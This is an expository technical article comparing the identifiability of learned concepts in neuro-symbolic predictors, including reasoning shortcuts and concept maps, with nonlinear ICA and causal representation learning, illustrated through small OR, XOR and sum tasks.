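# Identifiability of concepts in neuro-symbolic models compared with nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning

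## Two problems of recovering hidden variables from data

In machine learning, a hidden or latent variable is a quantity that affects the data but is not directly observed. For example, a dashcam records only pixels, so a person or a model has to infer from them whether a pedestrian stood in the road. Two research fields study when a model can recover hidden variables correctly without labels for them. One is neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules. The other comprises nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) and causal representation learning, which try to recover the factors behind observations such as images and sound recordings.

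In both fields, a model can fit the data perfectly and still get the hidden variables wrong. A neuro-symbolic model can predict every label correctly even though its concept "red light" responds to pedestrians. An ICA model can reproduce every recording even though each of its components mixes several of the true sources. Theorists in both fields study when the data rule out such errors, a property called identifiability.

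### Identifiability

A hidden variable is identifiable if all models that perfectly fit the full data distribution agree on it, either exactly or up to a stated class of transformations. This definition assumes unlimited data, so the modeller knows exactly how often every possible observation occurs.

Suppose a scale records only the combined weight of two parcels. Enough weighings determine the distribution of the total to any desired precision. The total is identifiable, but the separate weights are not, because parcels of 3 and 5 kilograms give the same reading as two parcels of 4 kilograms. More weighings on the same scale would not help, but an additional fact, such as the first parcel's weight, would make it possible to determine both.

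*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) describes an identifiable model as one whose true parameters can be estimated to any desired precision, given enough data and computation. The weights of deep neural networks are rarely identifiable in this sense, because the networks have more weights than they need and many settings compute the same function. Roeder and his co-authors therefore ask whether the function is identifiable instead. In practical terms, according to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), training an identifiable model repeatedly gives the same solution each time, up to ambiguities that the user can tolerate. This holds only if every run reaches a perfect fit.

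Generalisation, unlike identifiability, concerns how well a model does on new examples after training on a finite sample. A driving model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights can generalise well, since it will still correctly predict "stop" for new images from the same roads. An identifiable variable may still be estimated poorly from fifty examples. In their overview of the neuro-symbolic side, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) therefore ask separately what infinite data determine and whether a low label error on a finite sample guarantees a low error on the concepts.

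Identifiability is also distinct from ease of training. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can stall in a local minimum and never reach a good fit, and this happens more with some neuro-symbolic architectures than others. A better optimiser or a restart from different initial weights may fix a stalled run, but neither fixes a lack of identifiability, where a wrong solution fits the data as well as the right one.

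### Neuro-symbolic predictors

A neuro-symbolic predictor works in two stages. First, a neural network called the concept extractor maps an input, such as an image, to values of several concepts. A concept is a named discrete variable, such as "pedestrian", which can be 0 (absent) or 1 (present). Then an inference layer derives a label from the concepts using a knowledge base, a set of logical rules that an expert has written beforehand.

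In the probabilistic version of this design, whose best-known member is the programming language DeepProbLog, the extractor outputs a probability for each combination of concept values. The inference layer adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that lead to a given label:

p(y | x) = Σ<sub>c</sub> p(y | c) · p(c | x)

Here x is the input, c is a combination of concept values, and y is the label. The network gives p(c | x), and the rules give p(y | c). When the rules assign exactly one label to every combination, p(y | c) is either 1 or 0.

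The standard illustration is a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a dataset of driving scenes. The car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. Suppose the extractor gives an image a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, and treats the two as independent. The probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the predictor outputs "stop" with probability 0.92.

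Training uses images labeled "stop" or "go". The images usually lack concept labels, because paying people to mark every pedestrian and traffic light in every image is expensive. Training adjusts the network until the model gives the correct labels high probability, while the rules stay fixed. Researchers hope that the rules will force the learned concepts to have their intended meanings.

Other designs include the Semantic Loss, which turns the rules into a penalty during training; Logic Tensor Networks, which translate them into fuzzy logic; and abductive learning, which works backwards from the label to a combination of concepts that would explain it. Marconato and colleagues point out that these designs agree whenever the extractor is certain of its concept values, because the knowledge base then determines the label. Much of the theory can therefore be stated in terms of which concept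 values the network assigns to each scene, regardless of architecture.

### Concept maps and reasoning shortcuts

The concept map records those assignments. It is a function, written α, from the true concept values of a scene to the values that the model predicts. If grounding is correct, meaning that each concept picks out what its name promises, α is the identity: it leaves every combination as it is. Let β stand for the knowledge base, read as a function from concept values to labels. A concept map is valid if

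β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g of true values that occurs in the training data. In words, the model may misread the concepts so long as the misreading leads to the same label. The set of combinations that occur with non-zero probability is called the support.

A reasoning shortcut is a valid map other than the identity, and the driving rule allows several. In the table below, the first number of each pair stands for the pedestrian and the second for the red light.

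| True values | Label | Correct map | Swapped | Merged into "red light" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | go | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | stop | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | stop | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | stop | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

All three maps produce the right label in every row. A model with the swapped map predicts red lights for pedestrians and vice versa. A model with the merged map predicts a red light whenever there is any reason to stop, so it cannot distinguish between three kinds of scene. Merging several true values into one predicted value is called collapse. The table already contains every possible scene, so more data of the same kind could not tell the maps apart.

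The table assumes that the extractor gives the same output for all scenes with the same true values. But it might predict a pedestrian in some of the second row's scenes and a red light in the others, or spread its probability over both. The general definition covers these cases by making α(g) a probability distribution, the average of the extractor's output over all inputs whose true values are g.

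Mistaken concepts do no harm as long as the user wants only the labels, but they can cause errors when someone reuses them in another task. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, imagine moving the extractor into an autonomous ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency. If the extractor classifies pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance drives on when there are people in the road. The system's explanations would also be wrong, since its explanation for why the original car stopped for a pedestrian would refer to a red light that is not there.

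The 2026 overview connects the problem to the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed in cognitive science in 1990. Harnad distinguished discrimination (giving different things different symbols) from identification (giving each thing its intended symbol). The swapped map discriminates perfectly but fails at identification. The merged map fails at both, although it still discriminates well enough for the stopping task.

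### Independent component analysis and causal representation learning

In the textbook example of ICA, several people talk in a room with several microphones. Each microphone records a mixture of the voices, and the task is to recover each voice from the recordings alone. More generally, latent factors z₁, …, zₙ generate an observation x through a mixing function f, so that x = f(z₁, …, zₙ). The learner sees many samples of x but doesn't know f or the factors. To recover the factors, it relies on the assumption that they are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the others.

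In linear ICA the mixing function forms weighted sums of the factors, which describes fairly well how sound waves add up at a microphone. Nonlinear ICA allows f to combine the factors in more complicated ways, as a camera does when it turns the position, colour and lighting of an object into pixels. In the nonlinear case, independence alone is provably too weak to recover the factors, so recent methods add an auxiliary variable, an extra observed quantity such as a time index. As *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) explains, these methods require the factors to be independent only when the auxiliary variable is held fixed. The factors may therefore be dependent overall, although the literature still calls the method ICA.

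Causal representation learning also assumes that a mixing function turns hidden factors into observations, but it lets the factors influence one another. In the driving scenes, for example, pedestrians tend to cross when the cars have a red light, so the two factors are dependent, and the influence runs almost entirely from the light to the pedestrians. The learner therefore has to recover both the factors and the graph of causal relations between them.

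In practice, the word "causal" adds the idea of an intervention, a change to the mechanism that generates one or more factors. A technician who locks the traffic light on red intervenes on the light. Pedestrians still respond to a red light in the same way, and the camera still turns the scene into pixels in the same way, but the light no longer follows its timer. A causal model predicts the effects of such a change, which a model of the observed frequencies alone cannot in general do, because it represents how often red lights and pedestrians occur together but not which one would respond if somebody changed the other.

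In both problems, unobserved variables generate the input, and the learner has to recover them. In basic ICA, the learner has no labels or rule, and the factors are typically continuous and unnamed. A neuro-symbolic predictor has a label for every training input and a complete rule that maps concepts to labels, and its concepts are discrete and have names that people will rely on.

### Three small tasks

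Three tasks on two binary concepts, g₁ and g₂, are small enough that readers can check by hand which wrong groundings an assumption removes. The input can be an image of two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1. In the OR task, the label is 1 if at least one concept is 1. This is the driving rule, with 1 standing for "stop". In the XOR ("exclusive or") task, the label is 1 if the concepts differ. In the sum task, the label is g₁ + g₂.

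| (g₁, g₂) | OR | XOR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the basic version of each task, all four combinations occur in training, the labels contain no errors, and the extractor can assign any pair of values to any image. Marconato and colleagues use the XOR task in this form. The sum task is a smaller version of MNIST-Addition, a standard benchmark in which a model receives images of two handwritten digits from 0 to 9 and is trained only on their sum.

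The tasks allow different errors. Under XOR, a model can read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 and still predict every label correctly. The same reversal fails under OR and the sum because it turns (0, 0) into (1, 1), which has a different label. OR allows collapse because three of the four combinations share a label. Under the sum, (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have a unique label, so the labels determine both, but (0, 1) and (1, 0) share the label 1, so a model can exchange or merge them.

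### Where the comparison comes from

The link between the two fields dates from 2023. That February, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) applied the term "reasoning shortcut" to wrongly grounded concepts in neuro-symbolic models in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, a study of how such models learn one task after another. They proved that DeepProbLog fits its training labels as well as possible exactly when, for every example, it puts all its probability on concept values that the rules allow for that label. The true values meet this condition, but others may too. They described the data as running from inputs to concepts to labels, and did not model how concepts give rise to images.

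In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, a short paper from March 2023, Marconato, Teso and Passerini assumed that true concepts generate both the input, through an invertible function, and the label, through the rules. They credited the assumption to work on identifiability in representation learning, including a 2020 paper by Khemakhem and co-authors on nonlinear ICA and a 2021 paper by Schölkopf and co-authors on causal representation learning. Invertibility means that no two combinations of concepts produce the same image, so the image always contains enough information to recover them. If a photograph were too blurred to show whether anyone was in the road, a model could get "pedestrian" wrong for reasons unrelated to the rules. Invertibility rules out such cases, so any remaining ambiguity comes from what the training does with the information.

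In May, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues added style factors to the set-up, such as handwriting, which affect the image but not the label. They again cited causal representation learning as their model. They also noticed that both literatures use some of the same remedies, including training on several tasks at once and supervising some of the hidden variables directly.

The 2023 papers borrowed only a description of how data arise. They proved their own results about it by examining which concept maps leave the labels unchanged. In their overview three years later, Marconato and colleagues still expected that many techniques with identifiability guarantees could help against reasoning shortcuts, and wrote that nobody had yet investigated the connection to ICA and causal representation learning.

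## Why neither problem can be solved without further information

Theorists in both fields have proved that their basic problem has no unique solution. In nonlinear ICA, infinitely many sets of independent factors fit the same observations. In neuro-symbolic AI, a wrong concept extractor fits the training labels as well as the right one whenever the rules give two combinations of concept values the same label. Both proofs change the hidden variables of a correct solution without changing the data. In ICA these changes are always reversible, but a neuro-symbolic model can also merge values it should distinguish.

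### Linear mixtures

In linear ICA, the observation is x = As, where s is a list of n independent sources and A is an invertible matrix of mixing weights. A learner can recover the sources unless they follow a Gaussian distribution.

Suppose there are two independent Gaussian sources, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A scatter plot of many samples is a round cloud, which looks the same after a rotation by any angle. The rotated coordinates are again independent Gaussians, although each is now a mixture of both sources. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, derive this from the density. If U is a rotation matrix and x = Us, then

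p(x) = (2π)<sup>−n/2</sup> exp(−½‖Uᵀx‖²) = (2π)<sup>−n/2</sup> exp(−½‖x‖²)

because a rotation does not change the length of a vector. U has dropped out of the formula, so no amount of data on x can determine it.

If the sources are not Gaussian, a learner can detect a rotation. For example, two independent uniform sources fill a square, and a rotation by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. At the diamond's right-hand corner, where the first coordinate is largest, the second has to be 0, so the coordinates are no longer independent. According to *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022), Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that a learner can recover the true sources, up to their order and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain this intuitively with the central limit theorem, which implies that a sum of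 independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves. The learner can therefore find the sources by looking for the weighted sums of the recordings that are least Gaussian.

### Nonlinear mixtures

Non-Gaussian sources are no longer enough when the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved this in 1999 with a construction that goes back to work by Georges Darmois in the early 1950s. It turns any continuous data into independent components, whether or not these have anything to do with the true sources. For two recordings, x₁ and x₂, it works as follows:

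1. Replace x₁ by its rank, y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), the share of all samples with an equal or lower first value. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of x₁.
2. Rank x₂ only among the samples that have the same x₁. This gives y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).
3. Within each of these groups, y₂ is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. Knowing y₁ therefore gives no information about y₂, so the two are independent.
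4. If there are more recordings, rank each one among the samples that agree on all the earlier ones.

The map from x to y is invertible, so its inverse is a possible mixing function, which turns the independent components y back into the observed data. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes the procedure as a generalisation of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, a linear algebra method that makes vectors perpendicular one at a time. Each step of the procedure removes a new variable's dependence on the earlier ones.

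The trouble is that y₁ depends only on x₁, and x₁ is usually a mixture of all the sources. For example, let s₁ and s₂ be independent waiting times with an exponential distribution of mean 1, and let the recordings be x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ − s₂. With exponential waiting times, every way of splitting a given total is equally likely. The construction then gives

y₁ = 1 − (1 + s₁ + s₂) e<sup>−(s₁ + s₂)</sup>

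y₂ = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

The first component depends on the total wait, and the second is the share of s₁ in that total. Waits of 1 and 3 give roughly (0.91, 0.25), while waits of 3 and 1 give (0.91, 0.75). The components are independent, but each depends on both sources. Since this mixture is linear and its sources are not Gaussian, linear ICA would recover the two waiting times. A learner that also allows nonlinear mixing has no basis for choosing them over the total and the share.

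There are many more solutions. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the order of the recordings is arbitrary, and that starting from x₂ gives a different set of components. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* lists a second classic counterexample, which extends the Gaussian rotation to other distributions. It stretches each independent component until it has a Gaussian distribution, rotates the result by any angle, and then undoes the stretching. Each angle gives a solution whose components have the same distribution as the old ones, but are each a mixture of several old ones.

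Most methods for nonlinear ICA recover the factors in an unknown order and on an unknown, possibly nonlinear scale. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) calls this ambiguity trivial compared with the fundamental one, because each learned component still corresponds to a single factor.

### Disentanglement without supervision

Researchers in deep learning have pursued a similar goal under the name of disentanglement. A representation is disentangled if a change in one underlying factor, such as the colour of an object, changes only one of its entries. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data alone. Their theorem concerns two or more independent factors z with a probability density. For any such factors, there are infinitely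 many invertible functions T with two properties:

- T(z) has the same distribution as z.
- Every entry of T(z) depends on every entry of z. Formally, ∂Tᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j.

The stretched rotation has both properties if its rotation matrix contains no zeros. Suppose a method recovers z perfectly from a set of images. The same images could have come from the factors T(z), and the method's output is completely entangled with respect to those. Since the method receives only the images, it would produce the same output in either case, so it must be wrong in at least one. More data would not help. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the best possible accuracy as the data grow.

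Locatello and colleagues proved the theorem only for independent factors, though they expected a similar result for dependent ones. The theorem also concerns arbitrary data, whereas real images may have structure that favours the right solution. To test whether existing methods benefit from such structure, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to identify the disentangled models without labels for the true factors.

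### Two concept vectors with the same label

The labels and the rule give a neuro-symbolic predictor more information than these methods have. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues show that this information is still not enough to identify the concepts if the rule gives two concept vectors (combinations of concept values) the same label and that label occurs in training.

To prove this, let f* be the correct extractor, and let c and c′ be two different concept vectors with β(c) = β(c′). A second extractor f outputs c′ wherever f* outputs c, and otherwise agrees with f*. The labels do not change, so f reaches the same likelihood with different concepts. In the OR task, c could be (0, 1) and c′ could be (1, 0). For an image that shows 0 and 1, f then misreads both digits, but the label is still 1.

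The vector c′ need not occur in training. Suppose that every training image in the OR task shows either two 0s or two 1s. The two kinds of image then have different labels, but a model can still read (1, 1) as (0, 1), because the rule also gives (0, 1) the label 1.

In probabilistic predictors, a single pair like this allows infinitely many solutions. For an image of 0 and 1, the extractor can assign probability 1 to the second digit being a 1, and any probability to the first being a 1. The label 1 has probability 1 whichever value it assigns to the first digit. Marconato and colleagues argue in their study of continual learning that reasoning shortcuts affect any model whose training loss neither measures concept quality nor correlates with it.

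The proof assumes that the extractor can represent any function from inputs to concepts, so a restricted network might not be able to represent f. Without such a restriction, as Marconato and colleagues noted in March 2023, labels identify the concepts only if each label follows from exactly one concept vector. The driving rule would need four labels instead of two, one each for only a pedestrian, only a red light, both and neither. Labelling the images would then mean annotating the concepts, which is the work the rules were supposed to save.

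### How wrong the concepts can be

Yang and co-authors proved in 2024 that an unidentifiable concept can be as wrong as possible. Marconato and colleagues restate the theorem in their overview. It compares the label risk, the average of −log p(y | x) over the data, with the concept risk, the average of −log p(g | x), where g is the true concept vector. Both are 0 for a model that gives the truth a probability of 1.

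The theorem depends on knowledge complexity, the average number of concept vectors that a label rules out. If there are |C| concept vectors in total, the maximum is |C| − 1, where each label leaves only one possible vector. Whenever the complexity is lower, some extractor has zero label risk but unbounded concept risk.

All three small tasks fall below their maximum of 3. In the OR task, the label 0 rules out three vectors and the label 1 rules out one. If the four combinations are equally common, the average number ruled out is ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 1.5. The table also gives the largest share of images whose concept vector a model can get wrong while predicting every label correctly.

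| Task | Knowledge complexity | Largest share of wrong concept vectors |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 1.5 | 3/4 |
| XOR | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 1/2 |

The concept risk can be infinite in every row, because the logarithm diverges if the model gives the true vector a probability of 0 in any of the four combinations. The last column better shows how much damage a shortcut can do. The theorem also shows only that a bad extractor exists, not how often training produces one.

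### The form that the proofs share

In ICA, let T be an invertible map such that T(z) has the same distribution as z. Replace the factors z by T(z), and replace the mixing function f by f ∘ T⁻¹, which first undoes T and then applies f. The new model generates

(f ∘ T⁻¹)(T(z)) = f(z) = x

so the observations are the same. The Gaussian rotation has this form. So does Darmois's construction, once each uniform component has been stretched to match the distribution of one of the sources.

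In concept grounding, let α be a valid map. Replace the correct extractor f* by α ∘ f*, which reads the concepts correctly and then changes them. If an input has the true concepts g, the new model predicts

β(α(f*(x))) = β(α(g)) = β(g) = y

so the labels are the same. The extractor in the non-injectivity proof has this form, with a map α that sends c to c′ and leaves every other vector alone.

The two proofs differ in what is free to vary. In ICA, the mixing function is unknown and can always adjust to cancel a change in the factors, so only the assumed distribution of the factors limits T. In concept grounding, the rule is fixed, so α can only exchange a concept vector for another with the same label. However, α can change how often each concept occurs, because the predictor makes no assumption about these frequencies. For example, a driving model that merges every reason to stop into "red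 light" never reports a pedestrian. Knowing that pedestrians appear in a fifth of the scenes would be enough to reject that model without labelling any images.

Some errors would remain possible even if both the labels and the distribution of the concepts were known. In the sum task, if (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally common, exchanging them changes neither the labels nor that distribution.

### Invertible and collapsing transformations

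The map T has to be invertible because an ICA model must reproduce the whole observation. If T merged two values of the factors, the new mixing function would receive the same input for two different images and could not produce both. A neuro-symbolic predictor only has to predict the label, so it can discard any distinction that the label does not depend on.

This affects how easily a user can repair the error. If a driving model has swapped "pedestrian" and "red light", exchanging the two names makes every concept correct, but no renaming can help if it has merged them, because its output no longer distinguishes one from the other. The ICA ambiguity is milder in this respect, because even a badly mixed set of components retains everything in the data, and anyone who learned what the true sources were could compute them from the components.

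One way to prevent collapse is to require a second network to reconstruct the input from the predicted concepts. In the March 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues showed that perfect reconstruction keeps different concept vectors different but doesn't ensure that they are correct. When they trained DeepProbLog to predict the parity of three bits (whether the number of 1s is odd), it learned wrong concepts both with and without reconstruction.

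The maps that preserve a latent distribution form a group because they include the identity, applying two in succession gives another, and each has an inverse that also preserves the distribution. The solutions therefore fall into classes in which any solution can be transformed into any other. If every concept vector occurs in training, valid concept maps also meet the first two conditions, but a collapsing map has no inverse.

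If some vectors are missing from training, applying two valid maps in succession can change the label. Suppose (1, 1) never occurs in the OR task. A valid map can send (0, 1) to (1, 1), which has the same label, and can send (1, 1) anywhere, for instance to (0, 0). Applying this map twice turns (0, 1) into (0, 0), which changes the label from 1 to 0.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, obtain a group by considering only assignments that give each output of a network a different concept, which rules out collapse. In one of their examples, three outputs must take the values 0, 1 and 2, each one more than the last, with 0 following 2. The solutions are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Replacing 0 by 1, 1 by 2 and 2 by 0 turns each solution into the next, so this replacement is a symmetry of the problem. One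 concept label then determines the other two. However, a problem without symmetries can still have several solutions, because a replacement may turn one solution into another but turn a third into a non-solution.

Leaving out collapse can also create symmetries that the rule does not have. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of two outputs that must not both be 1. The solutions are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). If only assignments with two different values count, (0, 0) drops out, and exchanging 0 and 1 turns each remaining solution into the other. This exchange is not a symmetry of the rule itself, because it turns (0, 0) into (1, 1), which the rule forbids.

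Xu keeps all the solutions and lets each position have its own relabelling, but the relabellings are invertible, so some solutions cannot be turned into others. For example, if the product of two digits is 0, the digits could be (0, 0) or (0, 5). A relabelling that preserves the full set of solutions must map 0 to 0 in both positions, so it cannot turn one into the other.

In Xu's experiments with handwritten digits, models trained with ten random seeds made 94 errors in total in which the digits were wrong but the label was right. All occurred where the product was 0, and symmetries accounted for about 70 per cent. Many may have been ordinary misreadings rather than systematic shortcuts, because Xu estimated that independent mistakes on single digits would produce 6.2 such errors per seed, compared with the 9.4 observed.

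## What counts as recovering the right variables

A learned variable can differ from the true one and still be useful. Suppose a method recovers the temperature behind a set of sensor readings, but in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. The user loses nothing, because a formula converts one scale into the other. Now suppose a driving model's concept "pedestrian" is 1 exactly when nobody is in the road. This also changes only the scale of one variable, but anyone who relied on the concept's name would conclude the opposite of the truth. An identifiability result therefore has to specify which differences from the true variables are allowed.

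### Four standards of recovery

Let z be the list of true factors and ẑ the list of learned ones. The table gives four standards, roughly from weakest to strongest. Its examples use the two waiting times, s₁ and s₂, from the discussion of Darmois's construction.

| Standard | Relation of learned to true factors | Example of learned factors |
|---|---|---|
| Block of factors | ẑ<sub>B</sub> = h(z<sub>B</sub>), where B is a group of factors and h is any invertible function | the total s₁ + s₂ and the share s₁ / (s₁ + s₂) |
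| Linear map | ẑ = Az + b, where A is an invertible matrix | s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ |
| Permutation and element-wise transformation | ẑᵢ = hᵢ(z<sub>π(i)</sub>), where π is a reordering and each hᵢ is invertible | √s₂ and log s₁ |
| Exact | ẑ = z | s₁ and s₂ |

Block recovery means that a learned group of variables contains all the information in the matching true group and nothing from outside it. A method might, for example, separate everything about the pedestrians in a scene from everything about the lighting. The standard rules out little if all the factors form a single block. Even Darmois's construction then meets it, since the total and the share together determine both waiting times.

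Linear recovery still allows each learned variable to mix all the true ones, but only as a weighted sum. Roeder et al. proved that a large family of models that predict labels or other targets from inputs can recover variables in this sense. The third standard forbids mixing but allows any distortion of scale. It is not strictly stronger than the second, because it accepts √s₂, which is not a linear function of the waiting times. Linear ICA meets both standards because it leaves only the order of the sources and a scaling factor for each one unknown.

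Each standard treats models as equivalent if they differ only by a permitted transformation. All the permitted transformations are invertible, so a model that collapses several values into one fails every standard in the table.

### Why a named concept needs exact recovery

Most results in nonlinear ICA reach only the third standard, because independent factors stay independent if a learner reorders them or stretches each one separately, and the mixing function can cancel the change. A listener cannot tell from a recording whether a voice was loud or the microphone was sensitive, or which speaker should count as the first. Further assumptions can narrow the possible scales. For example, if the learner knew that every factor was uniform between 0 and 1, the only continuous change of scale left would be replacing u with 1 − u, but the order of the factors would still be unknown.

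This is rarely a problem for users of ICA, because the recovered factors have no names until someone assigns them. When separating voices, for example, a user can listen to each recovered voice and then decide whose it is.

In a neuro-symbolic predictor, an expert names the concepts before training. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a program that adds two digits. Its author would define ten symbols for the possible values of the left digit and ten for those of the right. A trained model may use the first ten for the right digit instead, and the sums will still be correct. This model meets the third standard, but another program that uses its concepts to read the left digit will get the digit on the right. A concept with a fixed name therefore needs exact recovery, meaning the concept map must be the identity.

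### Counting the valid maps

In the three small tasks, one can count the valid maps that meet each standard. The extractor can send each of the four concept vectors to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 deterministic maps. Of these, 24 are invertible. Only eight consist of a permutation and element-wise transformations, since a model can swap the two concepts or not and can reverse each one or not (2 × 2 × 2).

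Marconato and colleagues point out that if M vectors share a label, a valid map can send each of them to any of the M, which multiplies the number of valid maps by M<sup>M</sup>. If the map must also be invertible, the factor is M!, the number of ways to rearrange M vectors. In the OR task, one vector has the label 0 and three have the label 1, so there are 1¹ × 3³ = 27 valid maps, of which 1! × 3! = 6 are invertible.

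The table gives the counts for the basic version of each task.

| Task | Valid maps | Invertible | Permutation and element-wise | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 27 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| XOR | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The "invertible" column corresponds to block recovery with both concepts in one block. Linear recovery has no separate column because, for two binary concepts, it coincides with the third standard. The four vectors are the corners of a square, whose two diagonals share a midpoint. Linear maps preserve midpoints, so a linear map that sends corners to corners must send diagonals to diagonals. Only the eight maps that exchange or reverse concepts do this.

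The rule removes most of the 256 maps in every task, but what it leaves behind differs. Under OR, 21 of the 27 valid maps collapse some values, and four of the six invertible ones mix the concepts. One of these four works as follows:

| True values | Predicted values | OR label |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Here the first predicted concept is 1 when the true concepts differ, and the second equals the first true concept. In the driving example, the model would report a pedestrian whenever there is exactly one reason to stop, and a red light whenever there is a pedestrian. A user could still work out the true concepts from the two predictions together, but not from the first alone.

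XOR and the sum have no such maps. Under XOR, the vectors labeled 0 form one diagonal of the square and those labeled 1 form the other. An invertible valid map must therefore preserve both diagonals, which makes it a permutation with element-wise transformations. If some other technique could prevent collapse, that would be enough for XOR and the sum to meet the usual ICA standard, but not for OR.

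These counts grow quickly in larger tasks. If two digits range from 0 to 9, ten pairs add up to 9. With an unrestricted extractor, the label 9 alone contributes a factor of 10¹⁰ to the number of valid maps and a factor of 10!, about 3.6 million, to the number of invertible ones.

### The four invertible maps under XOR

The four invertible maps that remain under XOR show most clearly how the two fields differ.

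| True values | Correct | Exchanged | Reversed | Exchanged and reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the four maps, from left to right, the first predicted concept equals g₁, g₂, 1 − g₁ and 1 − g₂. The second predicted concept is the same function of the other true concept. Every predicted concept is an invertible function of exactly one true concept, so an ICA researcher would call all four maps a success.

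For a neuro-symbolic predictor, three of the four maps are reasoning shortcuts. If the four combinations are equally common, the second and fourth maps get the whole concept vector right for half of the images. The third, reversed map never does, so its concept accuracy is zero, although it preserves all the information and keeps the concepts separate.

The other 12 valid maps fail both standards. In one example from Marconato and colleagues, (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and (1, 1) becomes (0, 0), while the other two vectors stay the same. The first predicted concept is then always 0, and the second always equals the label.

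### Intended semantics when the rules are learned

The models discussed so far use fixed rules. Many others learn the inference layer together with the concepts, for example as a linear layer or a table that assigns a label to each concept vector. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory of reasoning shortcuts to such models.

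Without a given rule or concept labels, the learned concepts are anonymous, and users have to match them to names afterwards. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore return to the standard of ICA and causal representation learning, but add a condition on the rule. Let β* be the true rule. A model with the concept map α and the learned rule β has the intended semantics if

α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c)))

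for all concept vectors g and c, where P is a reordering of the concepts and ψ applies a separate invertible function to each one. In words, the model may reorder the concepts and relabel their values, provided that its rule first undoes these changes and then applies the true rule. The predictions are then correct for every combination of concepts, including combinations that never occurred in training.

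In the sum task, suppose the model reverses the first concept, so that c₁ = 1 − g₁ and c₂ = g₂. The fixed rule c₁ + c₂ would give the wrong label for every image, but a learned rule can predict (1 − c₁) + c₂, which equals g₁ + g₂. This model has the intended semantics, and a user who notices the reversal can read both the concept and the rule correctly. The learned rule cancels the change in the concept, as the mixing function in ICA cancels a change in the factors.

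### Joint reasoning shortcuts

A learned rule can also compensate for unwanted changes to the concepts. The earlier map turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), (1, 0) into (1, 1) and (1, 1) into (0, 1). It is invalid under the fixed sum rule because it gives (1, 1) the label 1 instead of 2. But a learned rule can assign the label 1 to (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the label 2 to (0, 1). Every prediction is then correct, even though the first concept mixes both digits and the rule is no longer addition under any renaming.

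Bortolotti and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut, which is a model that fits the labels as well as possible but lacks the intended semantics. The concepts can be wrong while the rule is right, as in an ordinary shortcut, or both can be wrong, as here.

The rule alone can also be wrong if some combinations of concept values are missing from training. Suppose (0, 1) never occurs in the XOR task. A model can read both concepts correctly and learn the rule c₁ − c₂, which gives the right label for the other three combinations but −1 for (0, 1). Bortolotti and colleagues describe a larger version of this error, in which a model has to predict whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training pairs are both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. A model can reduce each digit to its parity and subtract the second parity from the first, which fits all the training data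 but fails on every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one.

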